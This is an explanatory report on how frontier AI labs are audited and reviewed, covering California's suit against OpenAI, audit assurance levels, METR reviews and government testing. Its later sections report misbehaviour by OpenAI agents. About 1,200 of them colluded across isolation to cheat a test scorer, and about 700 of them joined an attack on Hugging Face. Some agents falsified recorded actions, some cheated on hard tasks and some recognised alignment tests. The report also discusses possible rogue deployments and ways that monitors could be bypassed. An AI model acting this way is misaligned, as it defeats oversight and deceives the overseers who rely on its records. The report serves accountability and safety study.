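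On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in general, so the state does not have to show that the attack is one of the incidents SB 53 lists.

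Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In the weeks before the attack, he says, it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. If staff saw the signs and ignored them, the assurances may have been knowingly false, whereas OpenAI may have been sincere but careless if staff missed them.

The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes these as cases the company itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The number also depends on what OpenAI counts as losing control.

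Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Detrow and Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). He also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court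 had ruled on any of the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the suit.

The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and make each defendant pay a $2,500 penalty per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. Eighty violations would cost each defendant $200,000. If each misled customer counted as a violation, for example, a million of them would cost each defendant $2.5 billion.

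The evidence may be more useful to outsiders than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Internal messages might show whether staff ignored the warnings or missed them. But the public may never see this material if the parties settle before trial.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has opened an industry-wide inquiry. Such inquiries can take years, and opening one is not a finding that any company broke the law. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. A coalition of attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and data privacy laws (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). At least eight states had already sued the company over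 alleged harm to ChatGPT users, which is a separate issue from how it tests unreleased models.

### The case against mandatory reporting

Critics of mandates can point out that alignment testing is immature. This is a good reason not to write a pass mark into law, since companies would train their models to reach it and the requirement might outlast the test's usefulness. The argument is weaker against requiring companies to publish their methods and results, which outsiders need in order to judge how little a test proves.

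Mandatory reports may also become mere paperwork. A company can employ more people to write about safety without making its models any safer, and the public may be reassured just because the reports are long. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that it could give people a "false sense of security", though his concern was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 limits the paperwork by letting companies put the required information in their ordinary system cards, but this means it adds little to what careful companies already publish. It mainly affects less careful companies, and the legislature gave inconsistent voluntary reporting as a reason for the law.

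Arnold and Llerena suggest making reports periodic so that staff do not have to rush an assessment before a launch. They also argue that reports are of little use if they stay in a state agency that cannot act on them.

Companies have a stronger objection to publishing details that would help attackers or competitors. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The same concern applies to a detailed description of a laboratory's defences against theft.

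A law can meet much of this objection by requiring companies to give sensitive details to a regulator and only a summary to the public. The public has to trust that the regulator understands what it receives. Bonta's office announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Even a well-staffed regulator cannot discover what a company left out if it receives only the company's own summary. The regulator needs the power to inspect the underlying records, or an auditor who can.

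## What an independent audit is, and how much confidence it can give

In an independent audit, a qualified outside body examines whether an AI developer's claims are true and its practices meet a standard. The standard may come from a law, from good practice in the industry or from the developer's own safety framework. Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor needs deep, secure access to information that isn't public, which most outside testers of AI models do not get.

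### How an audit differs from other checks

A laboratory might claim that its model can't help a novice make a nerve agent, because a filter blocks every such request. Outsiders could examine this claim in several ways.

A capability test measures what the model can do. For example, testers might turn the filter off, ask the model 200 questions about chemical synthesis and score its answers. The score indicates how much safety depends on the filter, but not whether the filter works. In red-teaming, people try to get past the filter. A success disproves the claim that the filter works, but the claim could still be false if every attempt fails.

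In a peer review, experts judge whether the laboratory's conclusion follows from its evidence, but they usually take the evidence as given. A certificate has even less to do with the particular claim. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard* describes ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. Such a certificate may show that someone at the laboratory is responsible for the filter and reviews it regularly, but not that the filter blocks every request.

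An auditor may use any of these methods, but also checks the company's records. The auditor can compare the filter's logs with a list of every platform where people use the model, ask for unpublished test results, and find out whether staff followed the release rules. When Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on its feedback platforms, the logging was off too, so an auditor who compared the logs with the list of platforms might have noticed the gap.

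Many people use the word "audit" more loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on auditing whole AI systems, found that over half the documents did not specify the auditor's role. More than 66 per cent of the audits were only concepts or proposals. Most lacked an independent outside auditor, and the review concluded that they resembled evaluations more than formal audits.

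Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. An auditor who studies the flagship product may miss an internal model with wider permissions. The company may relax a filter after the auditor has tested it. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when it controls a chain of software tools. The servers that store the weights may be poorly secured even if the product customers use is well protected.

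### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). Each level includes the access auditors get at the levels below it.

| Level | Time | Access | Methods | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; reasoning text; the company's written statements | Private capability tests, limited red-teaming, a few interviews | "In three weeks we found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack" |
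| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal data on key systems; samples of logs; computing records; safety cases; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, comparing written policy with practice | "The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules for this model" |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights of all models; training data; full logs; authority to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | "There were no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" |
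| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; inspection of hardware and buildings at short notice | Several independent teams, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" |

These levels grade the audit, not the company. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a laboratory's safeguards are terrible.

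At AAL-1, the auditor still takes most of the company's statements at face value. The audit can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, or an obvious conflict between a policy and the documents. Brundage and colleagues concede that people in some other professions would not call this an audit.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can discover careless practices or a report that includes only favourable results. But the auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the audit team. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where the parties expect cheating, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

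Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. For example, that group might include any company that had, within the past year, built a system less than three months behind the best. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they said both dates were uncertain.

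They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for the largest laboratories, so cost is unlikely to be the reason they stay at AAL-1.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a different scheme, which rates the system and the auditor's access together. The lowest of its four ratings means that the auditor did not get enough access to judge, and the next lowest means that the system falls short of basic industry expectations. If the auditor lacks adequate access to any one stage of the system's life, the whole system gets the lowest rating. This discourages companies from refusing access, because they can't hide a bad result that way and still get a middling rating. But the overall rating is the same whether a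 company refused adequate access to one stage or to all of them.

The people who proposed the assurance levels are not neutral about auditing. One of them, Miles Brundage, led policy research at OpenAI and founded AVERI, an institute that campaigns for such audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models. These ties are a reason to check their optimism about what audits can achieve, though they are frank about what each level would miss.

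### One claim at each level

An auditor checking a laboratory's claim that "all internal use of our most capable model is monitored" first has to settle what the claim means. The most capable model may be an unreleased checkpoint, internal use may or may not include training and evaluations, and the laboratory might call a session monitored if software merely stores it. Suppose the auditor and the laboratory agree on a strict reading, in which a monitor checks what the model does whenever any copy of it uses tools inside the company, for any purpose.

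Suppose also that the claim is false. Fifty teams use the model, and one of them reaches it through an old program that bypasses the monitor. The managers don't know this.

**AAL-1.** Over three weeks, the auditor reads the monitoring policy, studies a diagram of the system and interviews the head of security. If the policy exempts cybersecurity evaluations, the auditor can see that the claim is false. But the documents do not mention the old program, because their writers had never heard of it, and testing the model through an outside connection won't reveal it either. The auditor can conclude only that the policy, as the company describes it, covers all internal use.

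**AAL-2.** Over several months, the auditor picks 20 of the 50 teams at random and compares their computing jobs with the monitor's records. The sample has a 40 per cent chance of including the team with the old program. If that team accounts for only one session in a thousand, picking 300 sessions at random from the whole company would work less well, since the auditor would miss the team about 74 per cent of the time. Interviews with engineers might improve the odds. If the managers knew about the team and left it off the list, the auditor could not select it.

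At **AAL-3**, the auditor no longer has to sample, because software continuously compares every computing job with the monitor's records. The old program's jobs should therefore stand out. The auditor also checks whether the list of jobs is complete by accounting for the company's chips. Suppose the chips provide a million hours of computing a week and the records explain 990,000 of them. If one copy of the model needs eight chips, the missing 10,000 hours could keep about seven copies running day and night. The auditor can therefore put an upper limit on unmonitored use but can't prove that there is none. The claim could also be false if someone has tampered with the monitoring records or copied the weights to computers outside the company's accounts.

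At **AAL-4**, several teams with no shared tools or staff check the chips directly, inspect buildings without warning and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. The records reveal any known kind of tampering. The claim could then be false only if the company had found a way to evade the checks that well-funded experts had not thought of, or if a trusted cryptographic method had an unknown flaw.

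At every level, the auditor's conclusion applies to a specific period. If a team installs a new program after an AAL-2 audit ends, the audited claim may become false without making the audit wrong.

The claim also concerns only coverage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for assessors to check detection and the handling of flags as well. A reader told only that an auditor confirmed "complete monitoring" might assume the auditor had confirmed all three.

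### How AI companies describe outside assessment

The industry's own accounts focus on outside checks of models and tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three services an outside body can provide: confirming the developer's work, testing the model with its own methods, and lending the developer expertise and staff.

Outside experts can check a developer's risk assessment in several ways. They may rerun a test, which can expose scoring errors or show that a small change in wording alters the result. They may review the method and find, for example, that a supposed test of bioweapons ability measures only general knowledge of microbiology. Or they may examine all the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. A review of the method cannot catch a fault that appears only when somebody runs the test, so a developer that chooses just one of these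 checks may miss the most important error.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that every report state which claim the evaluation was meant to test. The claim may be that a model has an ability, that a safeguard withstands attack, or that one model outperforms another. It also recommends that the report describe the "harness" (the tools and software through which the model works) and the budget of time and computing.

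These details can change a result considerably. When the UK AI Security Institute gave models ten times as much text to work with in simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the largest amount tested.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to look for cheating, refusals, faulty questions and deliberate underperformance. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers excluded successes achieved by cheating. When Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of samples its reasoning showed signs that it recognised an alignment test. An audit report that omitted such details would be less useful, whatever its assurance level.

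Auditors and companies disagree more about what outsiders should examine, and who decides, than about how to run a good test. The Frontier Model Forum leaves broader AI auditing out of its report, says that outside assessments do not replace internal processes, and describes developers as choosing when and how deeply to involve assessors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria, widen the scope when they find something unexpected, and examine how the company makes decisions. Under the Forum's approach, the company might invite the auditor of the monitoring claim to test the monitor but not to look for the old program.

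The gap has narrowed since the Forum's report appeared in August 2025. In its playbook, OpenAI defines an "assessment" broadly enough to include interviews and reviews of documents and processes. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Whether embedded evaluation amounts to an audit depends on what the evaluators are allowed to examine and publish.

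### What an audit adds, and the objections

Audits can find selective or mistaken reports, cover labs' internal use of their models, and check secret information without publishing it. Each of these advantages depends on the kind of audit.

#### Finding what a report leaves out

An auditor with the full records could find test results that a selective report leaves out, but one who receives only the published report and a signed statement probably could not. Audits therefore begin to offer this advantage at about AAL-2, which is above the minimum that Brundage and colleagues recommend for the industry.

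In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying their size, their access to a model's inner workings and the number of queries they could make. Access to the inner workings was decisive in one task, which was to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or substituted its answer to a different input. Extra queries and computing mattered more for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently.

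A company that won't let an auditor inspect a model's internals can therefore compensate for some purposes by allowing more queries, but extra queries are a poor substitute when the auditor needs to detect manipulated evidence. The manipulation experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models. There is also some evidence from language models. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

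*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outside assessors should work, what they should cover or how they should disclose results. Brundage and colleagues agree that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist. Critics therefore have a strong objection to a verdict such as "the company's safeguards are adequate". The objection is much weaker when an auditor checks a factual claim, because discovering that one team's sessions bypass the monitor requires no industry standard.

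In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed a law on standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts to recommend, in November, whether the state should define what counts as an adequate AI audit. A definition could prevent companies from calling a brief test an audit, but if it is too rigid, auditors may check only its requirements and miss a danger it doesn't list.

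#### Measuring alignment

Better access to records does not make a weak alignment test more reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results become less reliable as systems grow more complex. OpenAI notes that its recommendations do not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment.

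An auditor can therefore be almost certain that a laboratory ran its alignment tests properly and reported every result, even though nobody knows how the model will behave in an untested situation. Brundage and colleagues think that even an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques.

This objection limits what auditors can conclude about a model's disposition. It does not apply in the same way to claims about who can copy the weights, which sessions the monitor checked or whether managers followed the release rules. These claims are about the company, and other industries have long audited claims of this kind.

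#### Covering internal use, and keeping up with it

Charnock and colleagues point out that tests through an external connection can't show whether a company's internal safeguards work. An auditor inside the company can examine those safeguards directly. An AAL-1 audit concentrates on one system, so it offers little of this benefit.

Few people can do these audits. An auditor of internal use may need to understand alignment, computer security and the company's management. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. City AM reports that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance services, but a firm that can certify a management system may not be able to find a hidden way to bypass a monitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining specialist organisations under a lead auditor and training academic researchers. If legal requirements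 for audits grow faster than the profession, the audits may be shallow.

The findings also go out of date quickly, sometimes within days or weeks. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. If a finding about a monitor's settings stays accurate for two weeks, someone relying on a quarterly report would have outdated information for 11 of every 13 weeks, unless the auditor also published a notice when the settings changed. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions lapse automatically when a condition behind them no longer holds. They would use automated checks for settings that can change overnight, and review slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year.

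#### Keeping secrets without giving false reassurance

Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and possible buyers. An AI laboratory could likewise divide sensitive material about its defences among a few auditors and publish only their conclusions. The public would then learn whether the defences work as the company claims without thieves learning how they work, unless an auditor leaked the details.

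Under this arrangement, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company. Readers still cannot inspect the evidence, so the audit helps only if the auditor is competent and free to report bad news. That freedom depends partly on who chooses and pays the auditor.

Audits may also lead people to believe more than the auditor found. Financial auditors call this the "expectations gap". The public often thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. A laboratory could truthfully advertise an "independent audit" after a three-week AAL-1 examination of one product, and a customer might assume the audit covered the unreleased models that the laboratory's staff use every day.

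Brundage and colleagues would require each report to state its scope, its assurance level, anything the auditor left out and the reasons for its conclusions. If the company publishes only a summary, the auditor would attest that the summary is fair. The auditor could refuse if the summary omitted the assurance level or the date.

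## What outside reviews have found so far

METR has published a series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and used confidential evidence in several of them. It has accepted each of Anthropic's conclusions about the level of risk, but has often found the evidence for them weaker than the reports suggest.

### Four reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. An internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and an independent review by METR appeared with the report.

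Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer with both drafts can tell the public whether the redacted passages matter to the argument, which readers can't judge from the redacted text alone. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and, within a specified scope, future models.

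In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of the corresponding report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it considered several of the supporting claims weak. METR was confident partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model, so METR's agreement does not show that the original argument justified the release.

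METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR also used unpublished material, some of it from its previous review. It kept its criticism in an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

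Even if an inadequate argument leads to the right conclusion about a current model, Anthropic might apply the same argument to a more capable model and conclude that the risk is still very low when it no longer is.

The October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have removed passages but did not. METR made minor changes after receiving the company's comments and kept its conclusions. thezvi summarized the review as questioning the report's methodology but agreeing that the risk is low.

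### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

On 5 November, METR published a fifth review together with a much larger investigation. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains the claim that METR set out to check. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. In August, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold and invited METR to investigate.

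METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It received data on training and computing power, saw test results for unreleased models and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

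One important piece of evidence was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because it included new models that the company had not released.

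METR and Anthropic disagreed about how much Anthropic's AI development had accelerated. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

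Rodriguez's threshold concerns the speed-up due to AI, so METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration AI had caused. Its best guess was about 80 per cent. If the overall pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, just below the threshold. The same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.6 at the two ends of METR's range, so the threshold may or may not have been reached. On the 80 per cent estimate, AI alone has doubled the pace only if the overall pace is at least 2.25 times the old one, which is well within METR's range.

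Outsiders can't check that estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

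METR acknowledged that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion.

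### SecureBio's review of biological and chemical risks

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, carried out a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a post about the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5.1, cites SecureBio's report as a model for later reviews. In those reviews, an assessor would receive all the unpublished data behind a risk rating, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion about the risk. The post argues that Mythos 5.1 needed such a review because Anthropic's rating relied largely on subjective evidence and the company had disclosed no outside check of its unpublished information on these risks.

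SecureBio helped to develop several tests that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, including long virology tasks, according to *SecureBio*, a profile of the organisation. This makes it well qualified to interpret the results, but it is partly judging its own work if a risk rating depends on those tests.

### Agents inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including unreleased ones. This differs from reviewing a company's risk report, where the reviewer starts from what the company decided to write. The assessment covers 16 February to 16 March, and METR published its findings on 19 May.

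Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, got approval to publish the confidential facts it wanted to include, and then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to veto the public report as a whole.

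METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. For example, an agent might launch copies of itself on the company's computers and disguise them as an ordinary job. METR organised its evidence as a detective might:

- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents could take.
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt them.
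- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards.

A company could answer the concern by showing that its agents lacked any one of these.

METR saw no long-term power-seeking goals in training or ordinary use at any of the four companies, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an online summary of the full report. But METR acknowledged gaps in the monitoring. A companion summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), gives some of the evidence of misbehaviour. METR analysed 44 incidents and found that 16 per cent of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. Even an agent that doesn't want power might start an unauthorised deployment because extra copies would help it finish a task.

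METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against a company's security and monitoring. It expected this robustness to increase substantially in the following months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR did not give a probability or claim that a rogue deployment had occurred. Its conclusion was still less reassuring than those of its reviews of Anthropic's reports, perhaps partly because METR chose the question itself.

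METR also said that its arrangements with the companies limited the report. Any company could leave without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its confidential information. Suppose eight companies take part in a review like this and the assessor finds serious faults at four. If two of those four leave after reading their private reports, the public sees faults at two of six companies, or a third instead of half. Readers of the actual report can't tell whether any company left.

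Companies could also redact or anonymise confidential details, and METR mentioned these changes only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It stood by its conclusions, but the report doesn't identify which of the four companies has the weakest safeguards.

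### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests with a large number of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Many of them found a way to communicate and worked together to cheat the automated scoring system. While doing so, they broke into Hugging Face. The agents cooperated for days on work nobody had authorised, though this was not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started them itself.

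The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research. It describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The reviewers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay them, but gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

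The second and third visits greatly improved the evidence. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could easily make participation in the attack look more common than it was. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a search for every agent that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these.

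To check for gaps, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

#### What the public learned

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI's report covers the period from before the attack to the days after it, while the 91-page outside report focuses on how the agents collaborated. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigators added details about the agents' communication to what OpenAI had presented at a security conference earlier that month.

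About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Because of an unintended fault in the test, many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned work but joined because they thought it would help the group.

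The investigators also found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small experiments. When agents explained their interest in altering records, they said they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. This distinction may help predict what the agents would do elsewhere, but falsified records are a problem either way for a company that relies on them to investigate an incident.

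#### Reading the records with AI

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but the investigators could check only part of it.

They caught some serious errors. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it summarised an act without making clear that the act was malicious or deceptive.

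Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Having another company's model reread a random sample of the transcripts could have revealed some of Sol's errors, but OpenAI would have had to let confidential material leave its systems or bring the other model into them. Without AI, the investigators could not have covered nearly as much in the time they had.

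#### Scope and redactions

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover similar message boards that agents had used during training since May, or the agents' later intrusions into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

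The investigators also had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify it, so readers still have to rely on the company's own account of these matters.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had itself said that a fuller investigation should establish whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned remedies would work. METR expected this to take weeks or months.

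OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. It also removed some context about the training and use of the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. The investigators could not query that model, which OpenAI had deactivated. They said the company had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

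The investigators also admitted they worried that their work might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States.

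### Government testing

The British and American governments have tested some frontier models before release since 2024. That November, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, both then called AI Safety Institutes, published a joint evaluation of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks and got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

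In 2025, the American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. Combined with a method of hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take control about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

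CAISI can also test open-weight models without their developers' help. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, so it's useful that anyone with DeepSeek's weights can repeat this kind of test.

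In 2026, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and showed that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks. These results qualify the companies' claims about their products.

### When a second tester gets a higher score

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the tester gave the model a fair chance. In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests on which language models did badly at exploiting flaws in software. That June, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, reran two of the tests, giving models better tools and more room to reason. In *Project Naptime*, the team reported that the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one test and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the other.

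Later that year, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, got AI models to solve 95 per cent of a set of beginners' hacking problems on which Google DeepMind had reported 29 per cent. Palisade gave the models simple tools and several attempts. It also used different models from DeepMind's, so better testing explains only part of the increase.

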